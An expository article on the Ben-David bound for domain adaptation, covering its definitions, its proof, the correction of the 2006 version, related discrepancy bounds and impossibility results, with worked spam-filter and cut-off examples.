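# The Ben-David bound for domain adaptation and what it says about transfer to a target task

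## Learning on one distribution and being tested on another

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers trained on one body of data and used on another. A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to a class, such as "spam" or "not spam". Developers fit the rule to labelled examples, and standard learning theory gives guarantees about its errors only on further examples of the same kind. In 2006 Shai Ben-David, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, and three co-authors published an inequality that places an upper limit on a classifier's error on a different kind of data. A larger group extended the inequality in 2010, and it is now often called the Ben-David bound.

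*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) begins with a provider that trains a spam filter on its existing users' mail and wants to adapt it for a new user. The paper assumes that users generally agree on what counts as spam but that each receives a different mixture of mail. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) begins with one person who trains a spam filter on a work mailbox and then imports its settings at home, where many private messages resemble nothing in the training data and end up as spam. The same problem arises in hospitals. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) points out that a new MRI scanner produces images unlike those from the scanners on which engineers trained their software.

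### Domains, hypotheses and errors

The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the classifier will be used. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution D over inputs x, paired with a labelling function f, where f(x) is the probability that x has the label 1. If f(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, identical inputs can have different labels. The 2006 paper defined a domain as a distribution alone and assumed that both domains shared one labelling function. The 2010 definition allows the labelling function to differ between domains, as it might when two users label the same message differently.

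A hypothesis h is one classifier, a function that gives each input the label 0 or 1. The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers from which the learner may choose, for instance all filters that add up weighted word counts and compare the total with a threshold. The source error of h is the probability that h is wrong on a random example from the source domain:

ε_S(h) = E_{x∼D_S} |h(x) − f_S(x)|

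The target error ε_T(h) is the same expression with D_T and f_T. The new user cares about this error, but computing it directly requires labels from that user's mail.

### Why training error is informative within one domain

A developer cannot observe even the source error, only the training error, which is the share of mistakes on a finite sample. Linking the two requires assuming that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the classifier will later be used.

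*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) starts the argument with a single bad filter. Suppose its true error is 5%. The probability that it makes no mistake on 200 independent messages is 0.95^200, or about 0.000035. If a learner searches through 1,000 filters, the probability that at least one this bad or worse makes no mistake is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is below 4%. In general, for a class of |H| hypotheses and m examples, the probability that any hypothesis with a true error above ε fits every example is at most |H|·e^(−εm). A related result, Hoeffding's inequality, covers filters that make some mistakes in training. It limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from its own expected value.

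Counting hypotheses fails when the class is infinite, as is the class of all cut-off points on a line. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this around 1970 with a different measure of size. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. Rules that give the label 1 to everything left of some cut-off can label a single point either way, but with two points they can never give 0 to the left one and 1 to the right one, so their VC dimension is 1. For intervals it is 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable guide to VC dimension, because a family of sine curves with a single parameter has infinite VC dimension.

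The VC dimension is a useful measure because a class that can produce every labelling of a sample can fit any labels, so its success on half of the points is no evidence about the other half. If the VC dimension d is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a large enough sample brings training error and true error within ε of each other for every hypothesis in the class at once. The number of examples needed for this guarantee, called uniform convergence, grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

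### Why the guarantee lapses

This reasoning concerns a sample and the distribution that produced it. Kouw and Loog stress that Hoeffding's inequality relates an average to its own expectation, not to the expectation under another distribution. More source data therefore improves the estimate of the source error ε_S(h) but may not improve the estimate of the target error ε_T(h).

In an extreme case, all the source mail is in English and 40% of the new user's mail is in German. Suppose two filters agree on every English message and disagree on every German one. No source sample, however large, can show which is better. Exactly one filter is right on each German message, so at least one filter is wrong on at least half of the German mail, or at least 20% of the inbox.

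A change of domain can also hide the fact that a hypothesis class suits the problem badly. Within one domain, every hypothesis in such a class has a high training error once the sample is large. Across domains, Ben-David and colleagues noted in 2006, a labelling function can match some hypothesis throughout the source data and be far from every hypothesis in the class on the target data. They believed that such cases do not occur in realistic problems when the class is rich enough, but no theorem in their paper supports this.

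### Three kinds of shift

How badly a model can perform on the test distribution depends on how that distribution differs from the training one. The joint probability of an input x and a label y factors as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y), and each standard kind of shift holds one of these factors fixed.

- **Covariate shift:** the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, and the labelling rule p(y|x) does not.
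- **Label shift:** the class proportions p(y) change, and the inputs within each class, p(x|y), keep their distribution.
- **Conditional shift:** the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), changes. In the simplest case p(x) stays as it was.

Kouw and Loog call label shift "prior shift" and conditional shift "concept shift". *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) extends "concept shift" to cases where the class proportions stay fixed but the inputs within each class change.

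Suppose the only feature of a message is whether it contains a link, and the filter flags every message that does. The counts are per 100 messages.

| | Spam, link | Good, link | Spam, no link | Good, no link | Filter's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 36 | 4 | 24 | 36 | 28 |
| Covariate shift | 9 | 1 | 36 | 54 | 37 |
| Label shift | 54 | 1 | 36 | 9 | 37 |
| Conditional shift | 8 | 32 | 24 | 36 | 56 |

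Under covariate shift, the new user gets fewer messages with links (10 in 100, down from 40), but the spam rates are still 90% for messages with a link and 40% for those without. The filter makes more errors because more of the mail has no link, and those messages are harder to classify. It is still the best rule that uses only this feature. A developer can predict the 37 errors without any target labels by weighting each source message by the ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x), which is 0.25 for messages with a link and 1.5 for those without. The filter makes 4 errors on source messages with links and 24 on those without, so the weighted total is 4 × 0.25 + 24 × 1.5 = 37.

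Bickel and Scheffer (2006), in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, tried such weighting on nine mailboxes assembled from real messages, with labelled training mail from other, mostly public sources. They assumed that all users share one concept of spam. They scored each filter by the probability that it ranks a random spam message above a random good one. The unweighted filter scored above 0.99, and weighting removed 35–40% of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 when the user's inbox held many messages. The gain shrank when the labelled data had no examples of some kinds of mail in the inbox, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples.

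In the label-shift row, the share of spam has risen from 60% to 90%. As before, 60% of spam and 10% of good mail contains a link. The filter again makes 37 errors per 100 messages, but it is no longer the best rule, since flagging everything would make only 10. Unlabelled mail is enough to work out the new spam share q if one knows that the change is a label shift. Links now appear in 55% of messages, so 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.55, which gives q = 0.9. That assumption matters because the same rise in links could come from covariate shift. The unlabelled inbox would look identical, but the filter would make 23.5 errors instead of 37.

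Swings of this size do occur. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, reports one user whose daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. He also found that the wording of spam changed from week to week as particular scams came and went, which breaks the assumption that p(x|y) stays fixed. Real shifts often combine changes in p(y) and p(x|y).

Conditional shift is the most harmful shift in the table, and unlabelled data does not reveal it. The new user receives the same messages as before but wants most of those with links, perhaps because they are newsletters from shops the user likes. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to this kind of shift is impossible without labelled target data.

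The founding example, spam filtering, assumes that users generally agree on which messages are spam. In *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, Chang, Yih and McCann (2008) searched 2.7 million messages, labelled by Hotmail volunteers in April and May 2007, for near-identical messages with conflicting labels. They estimated that at least 8.1% to 21.2% of all mail was of this type, depending on how much of the conflict is attributed to labelling mistakes. A filter that gave every copy of a message its majority label, and made no other mistakes, would still be wrong on 1.54% of the mail. It is therefore fair to say that users generally agree in this data, but the disagreement is large enough to matter to a filter that is otherwise very good.

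### Representations

A function R, called a representation, usually turns an input x into features z, which the hypothesis then classifies. In domain adaptation, the goal is to choose features that make two domains look alike while keeping the information the task needs. In the 2006 paper's example, a program learns to tag parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and must then tag biomedical abstracts. The vocabularies differ greatly, but if the program describes words by how often they occur with features common in both kinds of text, nouns in the two domains get similar descriptions.

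Features can also do harm by turning covariate shift in the inputs into conditional shift in the features. The label probability at z is the average of f(x) over all the inputs that R maps to z, weighted by how often each input occurs. In the example above, a representation that discards the information about links leaves only one kind of message. That message is spam 60% of the time in the source mail and 45% of the time after the covariate shift, so the best answer changes from "spam" to "good", although the labelling rule for the original messages stays the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* rejects simplifying the inputs as a general strategy for estimating class proportions under covariate shift, because the method relies on equal label probabilities in the two domains.

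Before neural networks became standard, researchers mostly designed representations by hand or with a separate heuristic, then trained a classifier on top. At the end of the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues suggested learning the representation instead, by minimising a combination of the terms in their bound. Neural networks made this practical. A network's early layers compute features, its last layer classifies them, and gradient descent adjusts all the layers together. Developers can add a penalty to the training objective for differences between the source and target features. If training removes these differences completely, the result is an aligned representation, in which the features have the same distribution in both domains.

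### What the developer has to work with

The setting throughout is that of the 2006 paper, with labelled examples from the source, plenty of unlabelled examples from the target, and no target labels. This is called unsupervised domain adaptation. It is realistic for spam filtering because, as Bickel and Scheffer explain, users will not tag their own mail and privacy law keeps the provider's staff from reading it, though an automated procedure may still process the unlabelled messages. The 2010 paper also covers the easier case in which the new user has labelled a few messages.

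Under the bound, the target error of any hypothesis in the class is at most the sum of three terms: its source error; the distance between the two input distributions, counting only differences that hypotheses in the class can detect; and the joint error, which is the lowest total of source and target error that any single hypothesis in the class achieves. Before deploying the filter, the provider can estimate the source error from the labelled mail. Unlabelled mail from both sides may be enough to measure the distance, which does not depend on labels. The joint error depends on the new user's labels, which the provider lacks, and the conflicting labels that Chang and colleagues found are a reason not to assume that it is zero.

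## Deriving the bound on target error

A bound on target error requires a measure of how far apart the source and target input distributions are. The measure determines how loose the bound is and whether a developer can compute it. One early choice of measure made the bound false.

### A first bound from total variation

Total variation compares two distributions on every set of inputs B to which they assign a probability:

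d₁(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_B |Pr_S[B] − Pr_T[B]|

The supremum, "sup", is the largest value that the expression takes or approaches as B varies. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap. In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues used it for their first theorem:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|}

The last term is the average difference between the source and target labelling functions, taken over whichever domain gives the smaller average. Ben-David and colleagues expect it to be small in practice.

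The proof gets from the source error to the target error in two steps. Replacing the source labels with target labels, while keeping the source inputs, changes the error by at most E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs then changes it by at most the integral of |h(x) − f_T(x)| times the absolute difference between the two densities. Since |h(x) − f_T(x)| is at most 1, this integral is at most d₁. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the version with E_T. The d₁ term could be halved, because replacing the inputs can raise the error only where the target density exceeds the source density, and those regions account for half of d₁.

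Total variation has two faults here. First, nobody can estimate it from samples without knowing more about the distributions. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 points from each of two continuous distributions. No value occurs twice, so the set of the 1,000 source points contains the whole source sample and none of the target sample. The distance between the samples is therefore 2, even if both came from the same distribution, and collecting more points does not help. *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) cites a theorem by Batu and others that, for inputs with n possible values, any test using fewer than on the order of n^(2/3) samples will probably fail to tell apart some pairs of distributions with a total variation of at least 1/3. On the real line, where n is infinite, no fixed sample size is enough.

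The other fault of total variation is that it counts differences that could not affect any classifier in use. Kifer and colleagues give the example of two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. If one is uniform on [0, 1] and the other is uniform on the same interval with those numbers removed, their distance is 0.2. Yet a filter that compares a score with a cut-off could never be wrong on exactly those numbers and right on all the others.

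### The H-divergence

Kifer and his co-authors wanted to detect changes in the process that generates a stream of data, such as strength measurements of metal beams leaving a factory. They measured the distance between distributions using only a chosen collection of sets, those whose probability matters to the user. If each set contains all real numbers below some value, this distance is, up to a factor of 2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a classical measure of the gap between two samples.

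For classification, Ben-David and his co-authors chose the sets that hypotheses pick out. A hypothesis h picks out the inputs to which it gives the label 1. This choice gives the H-divergence:

d_H(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_{h∈H} |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|

It is never larger than total variation. In the ninth-decimal example, if H is the class of cut-off rules, it is about one billionth instead of 0.2.

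The H-divergence can also be estimated if H has a finite VC dimension d. On 2m sample points, such a class picks out at most about (2m)^d different subsets, and the set made up of exactly the source points is usually not among them. The uniform-convergence argument for training error then applies to the divergence. With m unlabelled points from each domain, Ben-David and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

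d_H(D_S, D_T) ≤ d̂_H + 4√((d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where d̂_H is the H-divergence between the two samples.

### Why a domain classifier measures it

Computing d̂_H from its definition would mean searching through all the sets in the class. Training a domain classifier does the same job. Let g be a hypothesis in H that uses the label 1 for "target" and 0 for "source". Write a for the share of target points that g labels 1, and b for the share of source points that it labels 1. Its mistakes are the source points labelled 1 and the target points labelled 0, so its balanced error, the average of its error rates on the two samples, is

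err(g) = ½(b + 1 − a)

Rearranging gives a − b = 1 − 2·err(g). The lower the error of a domain classifier, the larger the difference in probability on the set that it picks out. The definition of d̂_H contains the absolute value |a − b|. If H is symmetric, meaning that it contains 1 − g whenever it contains g, then the hypothesis that reverses every label turns a negative difference into a positive one. The largest |a − b| therefore equals the largest a − b, and

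d̂_H = 2(1 − 2·err)

where err is the lowest balanced error of any domain classifier in H. An error of 50%, no better than guessing, corresponds to a divergence of 0. An error of 10% corresponds to 1.6, and perfect separation to 2.

If H is not symmetric, the error of the best domain classifier can give the wrong divergence. Suppose H contains only rules that label everything to the right of a cut-off as 1, and the target points lie to the left of the source points. The best domain classifier in H then does no better than guessing, which would imply a divergence of 0 even though the distributions are different.

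Ben-David and colleagues noted in 2006 that even approximating the lowest possible error of a linear domain classifier is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They instead trained a linear classifier on a smoother loss that is easier to minimise. This classifier may have a higher error than the best one, in which case the formula gives too low a value for d̂_H and the upper bound on target error may no longer be valid.

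### The joint error and the sets of disagreement

The H-divergence concerns one hypothesis at a time, but an error is a disagreement between a hypothesis and a labelling function. To bound the target error without target labels, the proof uses a hypothesis in H as a stand-in for the labelling functions. The ideal joint hypothesis h* is the one that achieves the joint error λ:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = min_{h∈H} [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

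A small λ means that a single classifier in H does well in both domains, though the developer may not know which one. If no classifier in H does well in both, λ is large even when the domains have the same labelling function. The last term of the total-variation bound, by contrast, is zero whenever the labelling functions agree.

The proof must compare the domains on the set of inputs where h and h* disagree. Write ε_S(h, h′) for the probability that two hypotheses disagree on a random source input, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same probability on the target. The class HΔH consists of all the functions that give 1 where some pair of hypotheses in H disagree and 0 elsewhere. The HΔH-divergence is the H-divergence for this new class:

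d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup_{h,h′∈H} |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|

It follows that, for any two hypotheses in H, the probability that they disagree differs between the two domains by at most ½ d_HΔH. Two cut-off rules on a line disagree on the interval between their cut-offs, so for these rules the HΔH-divergence compares the domains on intervals.

If H is symmetric, so is HΔH, because reversing one of the two hypotheses reverses the disagreement. The domain-classifier identity therefore holds for d_HΔH too, and Redko and colleagues state it in that form. The domain classifier must come from HΔH, which is usually a richer class than H. When H contains a hypothesis that gives every input the same label, every set that a hypothesis in H picks out is also a disagreement set, so d_H is at most d_HΔH. Even the best domain classifier in H can then underestimate d_HΔH.

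Enlarging H cannot lower the divergence, because the supremum is taken over more pairs of hypotheses, and it cannot raise λ, because the minimum is taken over more hypotheses. Redko and colleagues illustrate the effect on the divergence with an example in which source and target points are so mixed that a linear classifier fails to separate them, but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well. The divergence between these two domains is therefore small for the linear class and large for the nonlinear class.

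### The proof

The proof relies on the triangle inequality for errors. If h is wrong on an input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two hypotheses disagree. The probability of an error by h is therefore at most the sum of the other two probabilities. The same inequality holds when labels are random, since |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ |h(x) − h*(x)| + |h*(x) − f(x)| at every input. For any h in H:

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*), by the triangle inequality on the target.
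2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)|, by adding and subtracting the source disagreement.
3. |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T), because h and h* are one of the pairs in the supremum.
4. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), by the triangle inequality on the source.

Putting the four lines together gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

and the last two terms are λ. This is the Ben-David bound:

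ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

The argument is symmetric in the source and target, so swapping them gives another valid inequality. The source and target errors of any hypothesis in H therefore differ by at most ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The bound so far concerns whole distributions. With m′ unlabelled examples from each domain, Theorem 2 of the 2010 paper replaces the true divergence with its sample value. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

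ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′) + λ

The square-root term allows for sampling error and becomes small only when the number of unlabelled examples is much larger than the VC dimension d. It contains 2d where the earlier estimate had d because a disagreement set depends on two hypotheses. If H picks out at most about (2m′)^d subsets of the 2m′ sample points, pairs of hypotheses produce at most about (2m′)^(2d) disagreement sets.

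This version still contains the true source error. Replacing it with the training error on m labelled source examples adds another standard term for sampling error. In the 2006 paper, that term is √((4/m)(d log(2em/d) + log(4/δ))), where e is the base of natural logarithms.

The 2006 theorems are stated for features z = R(x) rather than the raw inputs x. The derivation is the same with z in place of x, and the divergence and λ then depend on R.

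### An example with cut-offs on a line

Let H be the class of rules that give the label 1 to every number at or above some cut-off. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. In both domains the correct cut-off is 0.8, but the learner chose 0.7.

- **Source error:** the learned rule is wrong between 0.7 and 0.8, which has a probability of 0.1.
- **Discrepancy term:** the disagreement sets are intervals. The interval from 0 to 0.5 has probability 0.5 in the source and 0 in the target, and no interval shows a larger difference, so the term is 0.5.
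- **Joint error:** the rule with the correct cut-off belongs to H and makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ = 0.

The bound is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.6. The true target error is 0.1, since the interval from 0.7 to 0.8 is as probable in the target as in the source. The first bound, which uses the full total variation of 1, would be 1.1 and therefore vacuous.

All of the slack comes from line 3 of the proof. The learned rule and the correct one disagree equally often in the two domains, so the difference in that line is 0, but the proof replaces it with the largest difference for any pair of rules, which is 0.5. A bound that holds for the whole class still needs the 0.5, because a rule with its cut-off at 1.5 has a source error of 0.2 and a target error of 0.7, which equals the bound. A rule with its cut-off at 1 has the same source error but a target error of only 0.2, and source data cannot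 distinguish the two rules.

### The three kinds of shift in the bound

The spam filter that flags every message with a link gives a less favourable picture. Let H contain the four filters that are possible with this one feature: flag messages with links, flag messages without links, flag everything and flag nothing. The disagreement sets are then the messages with links, the messages without them, all messages and no messages. The discrepancy term is simply the change in the share of messages with links. Applying the bound to the three shifts tabulated earlier gives these values:

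| | Source error | Discrepancy term | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| Label shift | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Conditional shift | 0.28 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 0.56 |

Under label shift, the filter that flags everything has the lowest joint error, with 40 mistakes per 100 source messages and 10 per 100 target messages. In the other two rows, the link filter is the ideal joint hypothesis. The bound then includes twice the link filter's source error plus the target error it is meant to limit, so it cannot be lower than that sum.

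Under covariate shift, the labelling rule for these messages is the same in both domains, yet λ is 0.65 because a filter that uses only links makes many mistakes in any inbox, and λ adds up those mistakes across both domains. Under conditional shift, the messages are the same in both domains, so the discrepancy term is zero and the disagreement about what counts as spam appears only in λ. The bound is therefore most useful when some hypothesis in H is nearly perfect in both domains, as in the cut-off example.

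### Why the divergence must cover disagreements

The theorem in the 2006 paper had d_H in place of ½ d_HΔH. Leaving out the sampling allowance, it read

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_H(D_S, D_T) + λ

An example with two binary features shows that this is false. Let x₁ be 1 if a message asks for money, and x₂ be 1 if the sender is a stranger. In both domains, half the mail asks for money, and exactly those messages are spam. In the source, all spam comes from strangers and all good mail comes from known contacts, so the two features always agree. In the target, all spam comes from the hijacked accounts of known contacts and all good mail comes from strangers, so the features always differ. The class H contains two filters: h₁ flags messages that ask for money, and h₂ flags messages from strangers.

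Each filter flags half of the mail in each domain, so d_H = 0. The filter h₁ is always right, so λ = 0. The filter h₂ is always right in the source, so its source error is 0. The 2006 inequality therefore bounds the target error of h₂ by 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, but h₂ is wrong on every target message, so its target error is 1. Adding the reversed filters 1 − h₁ and 1 − h₂ to make the class symmetric does not remove the contradiction, because they also flag half of the mail in each domain and d_H stays 0.

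The mistake is in the step of the 2006 proof that compares the probabilities, in the two domains, of the set on which h and h* disagree, and bounds the difference by d_H. That step is valid if some hypothesis in H picks out the disagreement set. Here the set consists of the messages whose two features differ, and neither filter picks it out. Its probability is 0 in the source and 1 in the target, so ½ d_HΔH = 1. The corrected bound for h₂ is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which equals the target error of h₂.

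The mistake is easy to miss because the 2006 inequality holds for some classes. With cut-off rules, every disagreement set is an interval, and the probability of an interval is the difference between the probabilities of two sets that H does pick out. Each of those probabilities changes by at most ½ d_H between the domains, so the probability of the interval changes by at most d_H. In the two-feature example, the inequality also holds if H contains all linear classifiers on the two features. The best linear domain classifier then gets three of the four feature combinations right, so its balanced error is 25% and d_H is 1.

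Three of the four original authors helped correct the theorem. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) presents the bound as essentially a restatement of the earlier theorem with "a small correction". A footnote in its appendix identifies the incorrect inequality and states that the 2006 proof used d_H where it needed ½ d_HΔH. The 2010 paper proves the corrected inequality as a separate lemma, directly from the definition of d_HΔH, and uses that lemma to prove its main theorem.

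The correction affects how developers should interpret a domain classifier's accuracy. In the spam example, a domain classifier that uses one feature at a time is right only half the time, which would suggest that the two domains are alike. A domain classifier that tests whether the two features agree is always right, and only this test shows that source data cannot determine which filter to use.

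### Adding a few target labels

The same reasoning covers a new user who has labelled some messages. The learner can then minimise a weighted error, α times the target training error plus (1 − α) times the source training error. The true weighted error differs from the target error by (1 − α) times the gap between source and target error. That gap is at most ½ d_HΔH + λ, so this is also the most the two can differ when the learner uses source data alone (α = 0), and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1 − α as the target gets more weight. However, a large α makes the result depend on a small sample.

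Ben-David and colleagues derive the weight α that minimises their bound. Let A be the sum of the discrepancy term, its sampling allowance and λ. Once there are about d/A² labelled target examples, the best α is 1, and the learner should ignore the source data however much of it there is. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values chosen to resemble a text-classification problem, this happens at about 3,130 labelled target examples. If A is zero, the best choice is to weight all source and target examples equally. These choices minimise an upper bound, and the weight that minimises the actual error may be different.

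### The discrepancy distance

The bound so far applies to classifiers that are either right or wrong on each input. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the divergence to other ways of scoring errors, such as the squared difference between a predicted and an actual number. For a loss function L, their discrepancy distance is

disc_L(D_S, D_T) = max_{h,h′∈H} |E_S L(h(x), h′(x)) − E_T L(h(x), h′(x))|

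If L is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy distance equals ½ d_HΔH, the discrepancy term of the Ben-David bound. With the squared loss, it applies to regression, where the task is to predict a number. It can be zero for two different distributions, so despite its name it is not always a true distance. Mansour and colleagues also replaced the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the sample. Because Rademacher complexity depends on the data, it can give a smaller sampling allowance.

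They also used the discrepancy to choose weights for the source examples, aiming to make the source sample as similar as possible to the target sample, judged only by the disagreements that H can produce. But if a disagreement set contains target points and no source points, its source probability stays at zero under any weighting. In the cut-off example, half of the target inputs lie between 1 and 1.5, where there are no source inputs, so no weighting can bring the discrepancy below 0.5.

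Their bound on target error also differs from the Ben-David bound. It has separate reference hypotheses for the two domains: h_S*, with the lowest source error in H, and h_T*, with the lowest target error. For the 0–1 loss it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + ε_S(h, h_S*) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*)

The derivation again uses the triangle inequality. The target error of h is at most ε_T(h_T*) + ε_T(h, h_T*). The disagreement ε_T(h, h_T*) exceeds the source disagreement ε_S(h, h_T*) by at most ½ d_HΔH, and ε_S(h, h_T*) is at most ε_S(h, h_S*) + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*).

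The bound of Mansour and colleagues is tighter than the Ben-David bound when the same hypothesis is best in both domains but still makes mistakes. Suppose there is no shift, 10% of labels are random mistakes that no classifier can predict, and the learner has found the best hypothesis. The target error is 0.1, but the Ben-David bound is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is 0.1, because both disagreement terms are zero. They give this factor of three as an example of how far apart the two bounds can be, and *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) repeats it. For the spam filter that flags links, the bound of Mansour and colleagues is 0.67 under covariate shift, compared with 1.23 for the Ben-David bound, 0.85 compared with 0.93 under label shift, and 0.72 compared with 1.12 under conditional shift.

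The alternative bound can also be looser than the Ben-David bound. Suppose H contains only two hypotheses, g and k. In the source, g is always right and k is wrong 30% of the time. In the target, g is wrong 1% of the time and k is always right. The discrepancy term is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. For g, the Ben-David bound is 0 + 0.29 + 0.01 = 0.30. The alternative bound is 0 + 0 + 0.29 + 0.30 = 0.59, because it includes the full source disagreement between g and k, although g is almost as good as k on the target. Mansour and colleagues describe the two bounds as incomparable in general. When H contains a hypothesis that is always right in both domains, the Ben-David bound reduces to ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH, and their approach gives the same result.

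Like the Ben-David bound, the alternative needs target labels, which it uses to find h_T* and its error. Both bounds also use the largest discrepancy over all pairs of hypotheses, which caused the slack in the cut-off example. Germain and colleagues replace this maximum with an average over pairs drawn from a probability distribution on H, and they prove that the average never exceeds the discrepancy term. The learner must then output a weighted combination of classifiers, and their bound still contains a term that depends on target labels.

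## What no bound from unlabelled data can guarantee

The Ben-David bound and the alternative by Mansour and colleagues both contain a term that depends on target labels, and no better proof could remove it. Suppose a learner has a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample, and two target domains are consistent with them. Every target input has the label 1 in the first domain and the label 0 in the second. The learner receives the same data in either case, so it produces the same classifier. This classifier is wrong in one domain on every input it gets right in the other. Its two target errors therefore add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

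The same argument shows that nobody can estimate λ from such data. Source labels give a lower limit, since λ is at least the lowest source error in the class, but no useful upper limit. Redko and colleagues report that most of the adaptation bounds they survey contain a term that cannot be estimated, and that quantifying it usually takes at least some target labels.

### Odd and even points

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) constructed pairs of domains in which the discrepancy is tiny and λ can still take almost any value. A version with six points in each domain works as follows.

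1. The source inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 11, all equally likely and all with the label 0. The target inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 10, also equally likely.
2. H contains the rules that give the label 1 to every number below some cut-off. Two such rules disagree on an interval. Odd and even numbers alternate, so the numbers of source and target points in an interval differ by at most one, and the discrepancy term is 1/6.
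3. If the even numbers have the label 0, the rule that labels everything 0 is always right, and λ = 0.
4. If the even numbers have the label 1, raising the cut-off corrects target points but spoils source points. Every rule gets at least five of the twelve points wrong, so λ = 5/6.

A learner that fits the source data may well choose the rule that labels everything 0. The bound on its target error is 0 + 1/6 + 0 = 1/6 in the first case and 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1 in the second, where the rule is wrong on every target input. With n points in each domain, the discrepancy term is 1/n and λ is either 0 or 1 − 1/n.

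Covariate shift holds in both cases because it requires only that inputs found in both domains have the same labels in each, and here the domains share no inputs.

### Which assumptions are enough

Ben-David and his co-authors examined three assumptions: covariate shift, a small discrepancy and a small λ. They call a set of assumptions sufficient if some learner can come as close as desired to the lowest target error in H on every pair of domains that satisfies the assumptions. The number of examples the learner needs may depend on the desired accuracy and confidence but not on the domains.

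| Assumptions | Sufficient? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small discrepancy | No | The target labels may be the opposite of what the source suggests, as with the odd and even points |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No | The target inputs may lie where the source has little or no data |
| Small discrepancy and small λ | Yes | The Ben-David bound applies |

For each of the two insufficient pairs, they proved that for any learner and any sample size, there is a labelling rule that makes the learner's target error at least 50% with probability at least one half. In their constructions, H contains a rule that is always right on the target, so the hypothesis class does not cause the failure.

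The third pair, small discrepancy and small λ, is sufficient when H has finite VC dimension. A learner that minimises its training error on a large source sample reaches a source error of about λ or less, because the ideal joint hypothesis has a source error of at most λ. By the bound, the learner's target error is then at most about 2λ plus the discrepancy term. This guarantee does not require covariate shift.

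These results limit what can be guaranteed, but a learner can still succeed on a particular pair of domains that violates the assumptions. In the earlier cut-off example, the discrepancy term was 0.5 but the target error was 0.1.

### Reweighting can raise the error

The impossibility theorems cover every algorithm, including those that reweight source examples to resemble the target. Ben-David and colleagues also showed that reweighting can fail badly. In a version of their example, source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. Target inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1]. H again contains the rules that give label 1 below a cut-off.

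Without reweighting, the best rule on the source has its cut-off at 0.7. It is wrong only between 0.9 and 1, a source error of 0.1, and it gives every target input the label 0. Reweighting moves all the weight to source examples between 0.9 and 1, which have the label 1. The learner then gives every target input the label 1. With large samples, the target errors are:

| True target labels | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
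|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All 0 | 0 | 1 |

The learner has the same data in both rows, so it cannot determine whether reweighting will help. λ differs only slightly, at 0.2 in the first row and 0.1 in the second, and the discrepancy term is 0.9 in both.

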